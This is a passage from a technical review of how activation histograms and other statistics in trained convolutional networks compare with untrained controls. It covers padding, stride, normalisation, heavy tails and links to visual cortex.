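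Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain in *Mind the Pad* (2020) that with 224×224 images, ResNet's stride-2 layers use the padding only at the top and left. This makes activations differ between opposite borders even with random weights, but the filters become lopsided through training. The average trained filters near these layers were clearly lopsided, and retraining on 225×225 images, for which the layers use the padding evenly, strongly reduced the asymmetry.

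Alsallakh and colleagues revealed border effects by feeding an all-zero image to a trained traffic-light detector. The same test does not reveal them in an untrained network with He initialisation and no normalisation, because zero input and zero biases give zero activations everywhere. An untrained control needs noise or a constant non-zero image as input.

### Stride and pooling

A stride of 2 keeps every second value. In the circular example, the original output (0, 4, −3, −1) becomes (0, −3), while the shifted output (−1, 0, 4, −3) becomes (−1, 4). These outputs share no values, so the layer is no longer equivariant to a shift of one place. It remains equivariant to shifts of two places, which move the strided output by one place.

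If every shift of the signal is equally likely, the channel is still stationary after subsampling, because both remaining positions take each of the four original values equally often. More generally, keeping every second position of a stationary channel gives another stationary channel, and so does pooling. Stride therefore can't explain why a channel has different distributions in the centre and near the top, although it makes a single image's histogram depend on its exact alignment.

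A network with many strided layers is exactly equivariant to few shifts. Azulay and Weiss put the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so its activations are exactly equivariant to only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts. In their tests of trained networks, moving an image by one pixel changed the predicted class up to 30% of the time. Classifiers using early-layer activations changed their prediction less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. Azulay and Weiss attribute this partly to sharply tuned channels. If a channel responds only when a pattern is exactly centred, a stride can skip the response.

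The underlying problem is aliasing, where coarse sampling turns fine detail into false coarse patterns. It occurs even with random weights, and *Aliasing in Convnets* (Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues, 2025) derives its expected size and variance for one-dimensional strided layers at initialisation. Its harm depends on the data, and *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) found that stride can even help invariance when neighbouring pixels are similar enough.

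The proof also covers only shifts by whole pixels. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested trained models with infinitesimal shifts. They found that ReLU-type functions contribute substantially to the equivariance error because they create detail too fine for the grid to represent. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, so training can affect how equivariant a network is to sub-pixel shifts.

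### Centred subjects

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and the sky at the top, so photographs aren't stationary. An untrained channel that follows local brightness will have a different mean at the top than at the bottom. Training can add to this difference. In the traffic-light detector, one channel responded mainly to the upper half of road scenes and another mainly to the street. The street channel's map could come from a road-texture filter applied equally everywhere, since the road is at the bottom of these scenes.

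*Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017) shows that convolutions with padding can learn a preference for the centre by using the padded border as a cue to position.

Random circular shifts of the photographs can show whether a channel responds more strongly in the lower half because of where things appear in photographs or because of zero padding. The shifts remove the effect of the photographs' layout, apart from the seam where opposite edges meet, but leave the effect of padding. If the stronger response disappears after the shifts, it came from the layout.

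### Normalisation that carries information

Some normalisation layers compute a mean and variance over all positions of the current image. With circular padding, this preserves equivariance, because a shift changes neither number. But the layer also lets every position influence every other, so with zero padding, border effects can reach positions whose filters never touch the border.

In *Spooky Action at a Distance*, Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained one-dimensional convolutional networks to output each value's position in a sequence of 600 random values. With 32 layers and filters five cells wide, padding could directly influence only about 64 positions at each end. Without normalisation, the network learned positions only there, as equivariance requires for stationary noise. With instance normalisation, which uses the mean and variance of each channel in each sequence, it learned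 every position.

They suggest that neighbouring positions receive overlapping stretches of noise and that information can therefore pass between them through the shared mean and variance. To test this, they trained a network to tell apart two sequences whose only connection was a shared normalisation step. The network succeeded once the sequences overlapped by about half their length.

Batch normalisation had the same effect on sequences of 250 values in batches of four, but the effect disappeared when it used stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics. Tests of stationarity should therefore use stored averages. Pfrommer and colleagues report no untrained control, but random weights would be unlikely to pass positions along step by step.

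### What weight sharing changes

Equivariance depends on using the same weights at every position. Novak and colleagues compared convolutional networks with locally connected ones, which have the same connections but separate weights at each position. With infinitely many channels and no pooling, both kinds of untrained network have the same Gaussian distribution of outputs. This is because the final layer gives each position its own independent weight, so products of values at different positions cancel on average. Average pooling gives all positions the same final weight, so these products remain and the two kinds of network differ.

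Because convolutional networks share weights across positions, their pre-activations at different positions are generally correlated over random draws of the weights, whereas those in a locally connected network are uncorrelated.

Weight sharing also changes the histogram of a single channel. In the earlier example of uniformly dark and bright patches, the histogram of a convolutional channel had two equal spikes and a kurtosis of 1. In a locally connected channel, the weights have a different sum at every position, so over many positions the histogram becomes a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, with a kurtosis of about 5.9. The result for the outputs therefore doesn't carry over to activation distributions.

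### Random convolutions on photographs

Nachum, Hązła and colleagues (2022), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, studied how one random convolutional layer with ReLU affects the similarity between two images. They measured the cosine of the angle between the images, treated as lists of numbers, before and after a layer of 100 filters.

For images of independent Gaussian noise, the similarity rose as it does in a fully connected ReLU layer. For photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it hardly changed, and a line with slope 0.97 fitted the results. A random linear layer would also preserve the angles on average, so in this respect the layer acts almost linearly.

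The fully connected formula applies to each pair of patches separately and leaves a similarity of 1 unchanged. Two uniformly grey patches have a similarity of 1 even if their brightness differs, because each is a multiple of the other. Photographs contain many nearly uniform patches, whose similarity to each other therefore barely changes. Only pairs that include an edge or texture become noticeably more similar.

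This near-linearity depends on preprocessing. Once the mean is subtracted, a bright patch and a dark one point in opposite directions, and ReLU removes their negative similarity. Nachum and colleagues note that after mean removal and normalisation, the layer makes images more similar. The near-linearity also applies only to angles between whole images. ReLU still sets half of all values to zero on average, and the angles don't determine the histogram of any one channel.

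### Power laws in activation maps

We can split an image into waves of different spatial frequencies. In photographs, the power at frequency $|k|$ falls roughly as $|k|^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ near −2. Rotman and Wolf (2021), in *Natural Statistics of Network Activations and Implications for Knowledge Distillation*, measured the same relation in three successive activation maps of a trained WideResNet, a residual network with many channels, on CIFAR-100. The exponent was −2.20 for the images and −0.69, −1.57 and −3.26 for the maps, so power became more concentrated in coarse patterns from each map to the next.

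Rotman and Wolf did include an untrained network, and its spectra were almost flat. Taken at face value, this makes the power law a learned statistic. They attribute the flatness to the random Gaussian weights, but random weights alone shouldn't produce it. A convolution multiplies the power at each frequency by the filter's own power there. For a 3×3 filter with independent weights of variance $s^2$, this averages

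$$\mathbb{E}\left|\sum_d w_d\, e^{i k\cdot d}\right|^2 = 9s^2$$

at every frequency. Averaged over random filters, the output of a first layer therefore keeps the photographs' exponent. ReLU changes little, since two Gaussian values with a correlation of 0.95 still have a correlation of about 0.93 afterwards. The strides, the normalisation or the way of computing the spectra may explain the flat result. With only one architecture tested, the exponents need a control with several seeds and recalibrated normalisation before anyone can class them as learned.

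### Correlated positions contain less information

Stationarity justifies pooling values from all positions, but it doesn't make them independent. For a row of $N$ positions, where $\rho_r$ is the correlation between values $r$ positions apart, the mean is as precise as one from

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{r=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)\rho_r}$$

independent values. Suppose neighbours have a correlation of 0.95, as in Huang and Mumford's photographs, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. Then 55 positions in a row are worth about 2.1 independent values, and a 55×55 grid is worth about 4.5. The three million values from a thousand images are then worth only about 4,500. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.5, as they might after a filter for fine detail, each grid is worth about 350.

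The formula applies to the mean. The effective sample size for kurtosis can be even smaller, because kurtosis depends on extreme values, which cluster in high-contrast regions even where neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

Correlation doesn't change the distribution being estimated, but it makes the estimate noisier, possibly by different amounts in the trained and untrained networks. If training concentrates power in coarse patterns, as Rotman and Wolf found in their deepest map, trained channels there have fewer effectively independent values than untrained ones. Kurtosis estimates for the trained channels will then vary more from one set of images to another, so there must be enough images for the trained network as well as the control.

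## What do the channels of trained networks look like?

Most values of a trained channel fall in a narrow range, but a very small number lie extremely far outside it. After ReLU, positive values become rarer roughly exponentially as they get larger, which is a slower decline than in a Gaussian. Researchers have measured these shapes in several standard networks, but apparently no one has compared them with channel histograms from re-initialised copies. Some of the shapes would also appear without training, and we can often work out which from the published numbers.

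### Rare extreme values before ReLU

In *Filtered Batch Normalization*, András Horváth and Jalal Al-afandi measured pre-activations in VGG-16-BN, a version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation. They ran the ImageNet validation images through the trained model from PyTorch's model library in inference mode. They recorded every value after normalisation but before the learned scale and shift, so the values are in units of standard deviations.

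About 68% of the values lay within one standard deviation of zero, as in a Gaussian. But every layer had values beyond 7 standard deviations, which occur about once in 391 billion values in a Gaussian. A Gaussian layer with 512 channels and 16×16 positions would produce one such value in roughly every 3 million images, and the validation set has only 50,000.

The most extreme values, down to −140, were in the fully connected layers at the end of the network. These are harder to interpret because PyTorch's VGG-16-BN normalises only its convolutional layers, so it is unclear what unit the −140 is in. ReLU also turns negative values into zeros, so in a hidden layer −140 has the same effect on the next layer as −1.

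Horváth and Al-afandi found values beyond 40 standard deviations in ResNeXt-101, a residual network. In this network, the extremes were largest in the last convolution of each residual block and did not grow with depth.

In VGG-16-BN, the histogram of a randomly chosen channel in the last convolutional layer, number 453, looks Gaussian apart from a few values far to the right. Only 51 validation images raised its activation above 14 standard deviations, and all 51 showed people with masks. Four of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of mask, and they account for only about 200 validation images, so chance can't explain why all 51 showed masks.

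Kurtosis could easily miss this behaviour. The channel's 14×14 positions give 9.8 million values over the validation set. If each of the 51 images contributed one value at 14 standard deviations and all other values were Gaussian, the kurtosis would be about 3.2. With ten values per image at 20 standard deviations, it would be about 11. A study of rare detections should therefore also report the share of values beyond a fixed number of standard deviations.

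### How far out can an untrained channel reach?

Horváth and Al-afandi compared their values with a Gaussian, but varying contrast already gives untrained channels heavier tails than a Gaussian has. If the variance in a Gaussian scale mixture has an exponential distribution, the mixture is a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero and whose kurtosis is 6. This is close to what Huang measured for random filters on photographs.

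| Distance from the mean | Expected values in 9.8 million, Gaussian | Expected values in 9.8 million, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Over 7 standard deviations | 0.00003 | 490 |
| Over 14 standard deviations | practically 0 | 0.02 |

Values beyond 7 standard deviations are therefore weak evidence of learning. Dozens of values beyond 14 in one channel are better evidence, although an untrained channel with a heavier tail than a Laplace distribution could also produce them. The content of the 51 images is stronger evidence than their distance from the mean. An untrained channel's most extreme images might share high contrast or a coarse texture, but it would be surprising if they all showed the same kind of object. We could check this by looking at the top 51 images for many channels in re-initialised copies.

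Horváth and Al-afandi treated the extreme values as a problem in training. When a mask image appears in a batch, it distorts the mean and variance that the layer uses to normalise the other images. With batches of 16, this happens to channel 453 about once in 61 batches. Their method excludes outliers when it computes the mean and variance, and they report faster training and higher accuracy. The outliers still pass to the next layer, so this result doesn't suggest that a network would work better without them.

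### An exponential tail in a curve detector

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) studies channel 379 of layer 3b in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The channel responds to curves of a particular orientation. Its pre-activations have a mean of about −200, and only 11% of them are positive. The histogram of the positive values is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which indicates an exponential distribution.

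For comparison, a Gaussian with mean −200 and 11% positive values has a standard deviation of about 163, and its positive values average about 79. An exponential tail with the same share of positive values and the same positive average exceeds 800 about 10,000 times as often as the Gaussian. The two histograms would be hard to tell apart on a linear scale, because nearly all the positive values in both are below 400.

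To find out what the tail contains, Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations. The sample had equal numbers of images from each range of activation values. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves in the preferred orientation, and weak positive ones from flatter or tilted curves. Images with activations near zero tended to show straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative activations came from curves pointing in other directions.

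Strong activations are so rare that most images classed as curves activate the channel weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors, so they also weighted each activation by its size. They found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's total output.

The exponential shape alone doesn't show learning, because ReLU turns a Laplace distribution into zeros and exactly exponential positive values. Separately, the channel is selective for curves. Artificial drawings of curves drove it up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and the response depended on their orientation. Contrast could not explain a difference in response between two curves of equal contrast that point in different directions.

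A single channel that is positive on only 11% of values is weak evidence of learning, because under He initialisation a channel is equally likely to be positive on 89%. But Cammarata and colleagues report that curve detectors in general fire at only about 10% of positions. It is hard to explain by random signs why a whole family of channels would fire less than half the time, although the researchers selected these channels for what they detect.

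### Channel shapes in three architectures

Chapman and Farvardin (2024) measured post-activations of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 in *Interpretable Estimation of CNN Deep Feature Density*, an earlier version of *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*. The data sets were the handwritten digits of MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They retrained the last layer of pretrained networks for Imagenette and trained the other networks from scratch.

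They recorded activations at five depths and pooled each channel's values over all images and positions. Because ReLU produces many exact zeros, they measured the share of non-zero values separately, then fitted distributions to those values.

In VGG-19 on Imagenette, the share of non-zero values fell from 43% at the first depth to 9% at the last. An untrained plain network should average about one half, or more after max pooling, so training must have lowered this share considerably.

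The baseline share of positive values for ResNet-18 is above one half, because each residual block adds its input, which is never negative, to a new random term before applying ReLU. Treating untrained pre-activations as Gaussian gives the expected shares below for the small-image version of the network, which has no max pooling.

| Depth in ResNet-18 | Untrained (calculated) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
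|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 50% | 66% | 67% | 75% |
| After stage 1 | 69% | 68% | 80% | 67% |
| After stage 2 | 65% | 44% | 51% | 53% |
| After stage 3 | 65% | 24% | 36% | 38% |
| After stage 4 | 65% | 47% | 55% | 41% |

The trained values are above the baseline after the first convolution and below it in stages 2 to 4. After stage 1, two of the three values are within about two points of the baseline. A researcher who compared every value with one half would conclude that training makes stage 1 denser on CIFAR-10, although the calculation suggests almost no change.

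These figures are averages over the channels of a layer. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) measured the share of zeros in each channel of small networks trained on MNIST and of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, with and without batch normalisation. Channels in the same layer had similar shares of zeros, and results varied little between random seeds. Channel numbering is arbitrary, so small differences between seeds also imply small differences between channels. Normalisation lowered the share of zeros in the MNIST networks and raised it in VGG-16.

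The similarity is notable in the networks without normalisation because, in wide untrained networks of that kind, some units tend towards being almost always on and others almost always off as depth increases. If the untrained VGG-16 behaves this way too, training made its channels more similar.

### ReLU alone favours an exponential fit

Chapman and Farvardin fitted five distributions to the non-zero values of each channel: uniform, Gaussian, exponential, gamma and Weibull. They fitted each distribution on the training images and measured its mismatch on the test images by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit. Gamma and Weibull, which both include the exponential as a special case, fitted best. The exponential fitted increasingly well in deeper layers. The Gaussian was clearly worse in most layers.

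The exponential would fit better than the Gaussian even without training or heavy tails. If an untrained network's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian with mean zero, their positive values form half of a bell curve, highest at zero and falling from there. The best exponential fit to that half has a divergence of about 0.05. The best Gaussian fit has a divergence of about 0.19, because a Gaussian is symmetric and ReLU has removed the left side.

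The largest value is not a reliable sign of a heavy tail either. Li and colleagues reported that the maximum activation in the first layer of their AlexNets was often over 2,000, while the most active first-layer channel had a mean between 98 and 130. A Gaussian channel with a mean of 130 after ReLU has a standard deviation of about 326 before it. Its largest value over 3,025 positions in each of 50,000 images would be around 1,850, not far below 2,000.

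### The tail parameter

Chapman and Farvardin measured the tails by fitting a Weibull distribution to the top 1% of each channel's values. They report a parameter $\theta$, which they interpret using the scale of Vladimirova and colleagues, where $\theta = 1/2$ corresponds to a Gaussian tail, $\theta = 1$ to an exponential tail, and a value above 1 to a long tail.

The median $\theta$ rose with depth through the middle of every network. In every combination of network and data set, at least one layer had a median above 1. VGG-19 had longer tails than the two ResNets. In the last layer, $\theta$ was larger on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette than on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

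The formula in the paper does not match this reading. It gives the share of values up to $x$ as

$$F(x) = 1 - e^{-(\theta x)^k}$$

The parameter $k$ controls how fast the tail falls, and $\theta$ only rescales $x$. Doubling all of a channel's activations halves $\theta$ and leaves the shape unchanged. Vladimirova's parameter corresponds to $1/k$, not $\theta$. Reading $\theta$ as that parameter would classify an exponential channel with a mean of 0.5 ($\theta = 2$) as long-tailed and one with a mean of 2 ($\theta = 0.5$) as Gaussian-tailed.

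If the formula is a misprint and the software fitted $1/k$, the conclusions about tails are unaffected. If the software followed the formula, $\theta$ depends on both the shape and the scale of the distribution. A heavier tail gives a larger $\theta$ when the 99th percentile is fixed, but smaller activations also give a larger $\theta$. A rise in $\theta$ with depth could then mean heavier tails, smaller activations or both.

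A ratio of two high percentiles avoids the problem because scale cancels. In a Weibull distribution with shape parameter $k$, the 99.99th percentile divided by the 99th is exactly $2^{1/k}$. This ratio is 2 for an exponential tail ($k = 1$) and 4 for $k = 1/2$. For the positive half of a centred Gaussian, it is about 1.5.

### Did training lengthen the tails or shorten them?

The later version of the study concludes that networks have to learn their long tails from natural images. The earlier version conjectured nearly the opposite, that training on natural images suppresses the tails, after finding that $\theta$ grew much more slowly than the rate of one half per layer in Vladimirova and colleagues' theorem.

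The comparison with the theorem can't support that conjecture, because the theorem concerns one fixed image across many random networks and describes values much further into the tail than the top 1%.

Deciding between the two conclusions requires a comparison with an untrained network, which the later version doesn't include in its main text or appendices. That comparison could cast much more doubt on some of the findings than on others.

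| Finding in trained networks | Could an untrained control overturn the link to learning? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero values look more exponential than Gaussian | Yes | ReLU produces the same ranking from Gaussian pre-activations |
| Tails lengthen with depth | Yes | Drifting means lengthen post-activation tails in untrained networks without normalisation, and shrinking activations could raise $\theta$ |
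| Pairs of deep channels look independent at ordinary values but strongly dependent at extreme ones | Yes | A high-contrast patch can drive two unrelated random filters to extreme values together |
| The last layer has a larger $\theta$ on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 | Unlikely | Both data sets contain similar small photographs, so untrained copies should give similar values |
| Accuracy collapses when large activations are removed | No | The finding concerns what a trained network uses |

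The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is an unplanned partial control, because the architecture and the general type of image are the same but the labels and photographs differ. A larger $\theta$ on CIFAR-100 therefore probably reflects something learned, even if part of it turns out to be scale. Several training runs on each data set would show whether the gap exceeds the variation between seeds. The same argument does not work for MNIST, because its mostly black images would also change the statistics of an untrained network.

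### Removing the large values

In the later version of their study, Chapman and Farvardin tested whether the large values matter by removing the high activations from trained networks, and classification accuracy collapsed. This supports their view that the tail contains strong detections of objects and that treating it as noise would discard useful information. The result is also consistent with the mask channel and the curve detector, where people could see what the extreme values had in common.

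This claim is about how the trained network works, so the experiment can support it without an untrained control. But the experiment doesn't show where the tail came from. If the architecture and the images produced a heavy tail before training, the later layers would learn to work with heavy-tailed inputs, and removing the tail would still harm them.

The collapse could also come from the amount of activation removed rather than its position in the tail. In an exponential distribution, the top 1% of values account for 5.6% of the sum and 16% of the sum of squares. Setting the smallest 31% of the positive values to zero would remove the same share of the sum. If accuracy survives that but collapses without the top 1%, the large values matter out of proportion to their share of the sum.

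We could extend the test to untrained features by freezing a re-initialised network, training only a final classifier on its activations, and then removing the top 1% of those activations. A similar relative loss of accuracy would show that classifiers rely on large values even when training has not shaped the features.

### Gaussian values across channels

Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, found nearly Gaussian pre-activations in trained convolutional networks. They trained the networks using noisy gradient descent with weight decay until the distribution of the weights stopped changing. Their theory describes how the pre-activations for fixed images vary across the networks that such training can produce.

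In one experiment, a three-layer network with 100 channels per hidden layer learned to imitate a "teacher" network of the same design with one channel per layer. The projections of the channels' filters onto the teacher's filter, collected over channels, random seeds and moments in training, had a variance of 0.254, compared with an average of 0.039 for random directions. For the hidden layer's pre-activations, the corresponding variances were 64.4 and 2.3. Training had clearly changed the network, but the histograms of both the filter projections and the pre-activations remained almost perfectly Gaussian.

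They then trained Myrtle-5, a small network with ReLU, pooling and 256 channels per layer, on 2,048 images from CIFAR-10. Each channel gives a list of values, one for every image and position, and they found the main patterns of variation (the eigenvectors) among these lists. Using one pattern as the weights, they computed a weighted sum of each list to get a single number per channel.

These numbers, one per channel, deviated from a Gaussian along the leading pattern in the first two layers but were close to Gaussian in layers 3 and 4. The heavy tails in deep layers of other networks were found in a different quantity, so the two results need not conflict.

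Suppose every channel in a layer gives Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 10 on 1% of images, which are the same for all channels, and 1 on the rest. On any single image, the values across channels are exactly Gaussian. Across images, every channel has a kurtosis of about 77 by the mixture formula. The values can therefore be Gaussian across channels even when each channel's histogram has very heavy tails.

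*Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons* (2016) also compares units, but within one network. For each image, it computes the kurtosis over all the units in a layer, which is high when few units respond strongly to that image. The kurtosis generally rose through four convolutional layers and was lower in the fully connected layers that followed. Dividing each unit's response by its mean before computing the kurtosis made the kurtosis much larger, mainly because units with tiny means received very large normalised values. Rescaling channels by their means can create extreme values in the same way.

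### How the measurements fit together

| Source | Values in the histogram | Before or after ReLU | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and Al-afandi | One channel over images and positions | Before | Near-Gaussian body with rare extremes |
| Cammarata and colleagues | One channel over images | Before | Mostly negative, with an exponential positive tail |
| Chapman and Farvardin | One channel over images and positions | After, non-zero values only | Close to exponential in deep layers |
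| Seroussi and colleagues | One number per channel, over channels and seeds | Before | Mostly near-Gaussian |

ReLU accounts for much of the difference between the mask channel and the exponential fits. Horváth and Al-afandi judged the channel to be Gaussian based on its values before ReLU. If we kept only the positive values, an exponential would fit them better than a full Gaussian, and both descriptions would be correct.

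Whether a channel looks Gaussian also depends on the scale of the plot. On an ordinary density plot, the body of the distribution takes up almost all of the visible area, and 51 images in 50,000 are barely visible. A logarithmic plot gives rare values as much room as common ones. The mask channel may have a Gaussian body and a tail that starts well before 14 standard deviations, but an ordinary density plot would not show where the tail starts.

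Width helps explain why Seroussi and colleagues found Gaussian values. In their theory, each layer affects its neighbours only through averages over many channels, so individual channels' peculiarities cancel out. They also studied weighted sums of many values, which tend to be more Gaussian than the values themselves.

The choice of direction matters in language models too. In a comment on *basic facts about language model internals 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader reports that neurons optimised for sparsity often have two-peaked or strongly skewed distributions, and supposes that random directions look more Gaussian. By the kurtosis formula for sums, a sum of 256 independent channels with random Gaussian weights keeps on average about 1.2% of their excess kurtosis. If every channel had a kurtosis of 77, the sum would have a kurtosis of about 3.9. Channels that reach extreme values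 together, as Chapman and Farvardin found, would keep more of their excess kurtosis when summed.

The two results still seem to disagree. A mask image would put channel 453 far outside the range of its neighbours, and if many channels were this specialised, values across channels would not be Gaussian. Myrtle-5 was trained with added noise on only 2,048 images, while VGG-16-BN was trained in the ordinary way on over a million. Larger data sets or ordinary training may produce more specialised channels. Measuring both kinds of histogram in the same network would show whether the results conflict.

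### Trained and untrained histograms side by side

No study appears to have published a comparison of the histograms of individual channels in a trained convolutional network with those of re-initialised copies on the same images, although several similar measurements exist.

Seroussi and colleagues plot histograms from trained and untrained Myrtle-5 networks together. Training changed the mean, the variance or both, and the layer 4 histograms stayed close to Gaussian. But each histogram contains one weighted sum per channel, so the comparison can't show whether individual channels developed heavy tails across images.

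Rhu and colleagues tracked the share of zeros, one feature of the histogram, from initialisation to the end of training. A forum post, *Visualizing ResNet18 Activations*, compares a pretrained ResNet-18 with an untrained one as both train on MNIST for three epochs. It plots the mean and standard deviation of each layer's activations, which don't show the tails of the distribution. The networks reached almost the same error rate, 3.3% and 3.4%, but the post describes them as having "wildly different activations".

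The best available evidence that training lengthens the tails of activation distributions comes from Horváth and Al-afandi, who tracked an AlexNet during its first 2,000 training steps on CIFAR-10. They plotted the quartiles and extremes of the third convolutional layer's activations after normalisation. The extremes grew during training and passed 10 standard deviations. Every batch contained 64 images, so the growth did not come from a larger sample. The architecture and data set also stayed the same, so the changing weights are the likely cause.

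That plot combines all the channels of one layer, so it doesn't show whether a few channels or most of them changed. It also follows only one network, so it doesn't show how much the extremes vary between random initialisations.

A full comparison would be easy to run because the weights of VGG-16-BN and the ImageNet validation images are available to researchers. For each layer, they could measure the share of values beyond 7 and 14 standard deviations and the ratio of the 99.99th to the 99th percentile, both in the trained network and in at least 20 re-initialised copies with recalibrated normalisation. If the copies also have values beyond 7 standard deviations in every layer but almost none beyond 14, the moderately heavy tails would come from the architecture and the most extreme values from learning.

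## Which other activation statistics have been compared with untrained networks?

Researchers have also compared trained networks with re-initialised ones on statistics other than the histogram of a single channel. Untrained networks have almost no sensitivity to texture, but they already respond more strongly to particular spatial frequencies. They also partly resemble the visual cortex, although studies disagree about whether training increases or reduces the resemblance. The spread of energy over first-layer filters comes from training but depends little on whether the labels are correct.

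### Colour and spatial opponency

Many cells in the eye and the early visual cortex are opponent, meaning one stimulus raises their activity above its resting level and another lowers it. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) looked for the same behaviour in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each network had two "retina" layers, the second with between 1 and 32 channels, followed by up to four "ventral" layers. They trained ten networks of each design.

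A channel's resting level was its response to a black image. A channel counted as spatially opponent if at least one striped grey pattern produced a response above that level and at least one produced a response below it. The test for colour opponency was the same but used uniform colours from around the hue circle.

When the second retina layer was very narrow, almost all its channels showed both colour and spatial opponency, while most channels in the next layer did not. Untrained networks with Xavier initialisation, which scales a layer's weights by its numbers of inputs and outputs, never showed either kind. Harris and colleagues concluded that all the opponency comes from training.

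The definition may explain that "never". With zero biases, the resting level is zero in every layer. A ReLU output cannot fall below zero, so no stimulus can inhibit the channel, whatever its weights are.

Pre-activations would give a different answer. On a uniform colour with values $R$, $G$ and $B$, a first-layer filter with zero bias computes

$$z = rR + gG + bB$$

where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the sums of its weights over the three colour channels. In an untrained filter, each sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all three have the same sign a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters of filters, one pure colour gives a positive value and another a negative one. By this measure, 75% of untrained first-layer channels are colour-opponent.

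The formula also explains a regularity that Harris and colleagues did find in untrained networks. Untrained channels responded most strongly to red, yellow, green, cyan, blue or magenta, the hues at which every RGB value is at its minimum or maximum. Between two neighbouring hues on this list, only one of the three values changes, so $z$ changes linearly and is highest at one of the two hues. Training shifted the preferences towards green and magenta, and some channels came to prefer hues between the six, such as orange-red.

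Harris and colleagues also drew weights from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of a trained network's filters at the same depth. Some channels were now opponent, so the researchers attributed part of the effect to simple filter statistics. But the opponent channels were not concentrated in the narrow layer, and some channels responded to no stimulus, which did not happen in trained networks. Opponency would be impossible here too if all the biases were zero, so at least some were probably non-zero. The biases may therefore explain the difference between the two controls better than the weights do.

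When Harris and colleagues randomly shuffled the colour channels of each training image, most colour opponency disappeared but spatial opponency remained. When they rotated all hues by 90° before training, the preference for orange-red shifted by 90° to green. These networks had the same architecture and training method, so the definition of opponency cannot explain the differences between them.

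### Texture responses in the second layer

V1 and V2 are the first two areas of the visual cortex. Neurons in V2 respond more strongly to natural-looking textures than to noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns, while V1 neurons respond about equally to both. In *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018) asked whether the first two layers of a trained AlexNet variant differ in the same way. They used 225 synthetic textures from 15 families, 225 matching noise images, and published recordings from 102 V1 and 103 V2 neurons in macaques.

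For each unit, they computed a modulation index from its responses to texture and noise:

$$M = \frac{r_{\text{texture}} - r_{\text{noise}}}{r_{\text{texture}} + r_{\text{noise}}}$$

An index of 0.18 means the response to texture is about 44% stronger than the response to noise. The controls used weights redrawn 100 times, either in the second layer alone or in both layers.

| | First layer or V1 | Second layer or V2 |
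|---|---|---|
| Macaque neurons | about 0.00 | about 0.12 |
| Trained network | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Second layer random | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Both layers random | −0.02 | 0.01 |

A random second layer keeps a little over a quarter of the effect if its input comes from trained filters. If both layers are random, almost none of the effect remains, so the architecture alone does not produce the texture response.

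We might expect the slightly negative values in the first layer because of heavy tails, an effect that doesn't require training. A linear filter's output has the same variance for a texture and its noise version, but the texture's edges make the tails heavier. For equal variance, a heavy-tailed distribution has a smaller average absolute value. If the output is Laplace-distributed for texture and Gaussian for noise, the averages after ReLU are 0.354 and 0.399 standard deviations, which gives an index of −0.06 before pooling.

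The control is limited because Laskar and colleagues compared many random draws with only one trained network, and because they drew the random weights uniformly between −1 and 1. Those weights have a standard deviation of 0.58, about eight times what He initialisation gives for AlexNet's 11×11 colour filters. In a plain ReLU network the scale would not affect the index, but AlexNet also has local response normalisation, which divides each value by a constant plus a term that depends on neighbouring channels. Larger weights make that division stronger, so weights drawn from the original initialisation scheme might give somewhat different numbers.

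Laskar and colleagues also report no significant difference between the two random layers, although their p-value is 0.0025. The size of the gap is more informative than the p-value. The gap between the random layers is 0.03, which is small compared with the gap of 0.22 between the trained layers.

Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, analysed the same V1 and V2 recordings, along with recordings from a later area, V4. They used regression to predict each neuron's firing rate from the activations of an AlexNet-type network. They trained each stage of the network separately, without labels, on short artificial videos made from ImageNet photographs. This network predicted firing rates in all three areas better than the same architecture trained to recognise objects. Because the architecture was the same, the advantage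 must come from how the networks were trained.

### Similarity to visual cortex

Studies of larger brain areas often use representational similarity analysis. For every pair of images, researchers calculate how much a layer's activation patterns differ and how much the brain's response patterns differ. They then correlate the two lists of differences. A high correlation means that images with similar activation patterns in the layer also tend to have similar response patterns in the brain.

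Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, compared networks with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area involved in recognising objects. They used brain scans of 15 adults who looked at 92 images. An untrained variant of AlexNet matched IT better overall than the standard trained AlexNet.

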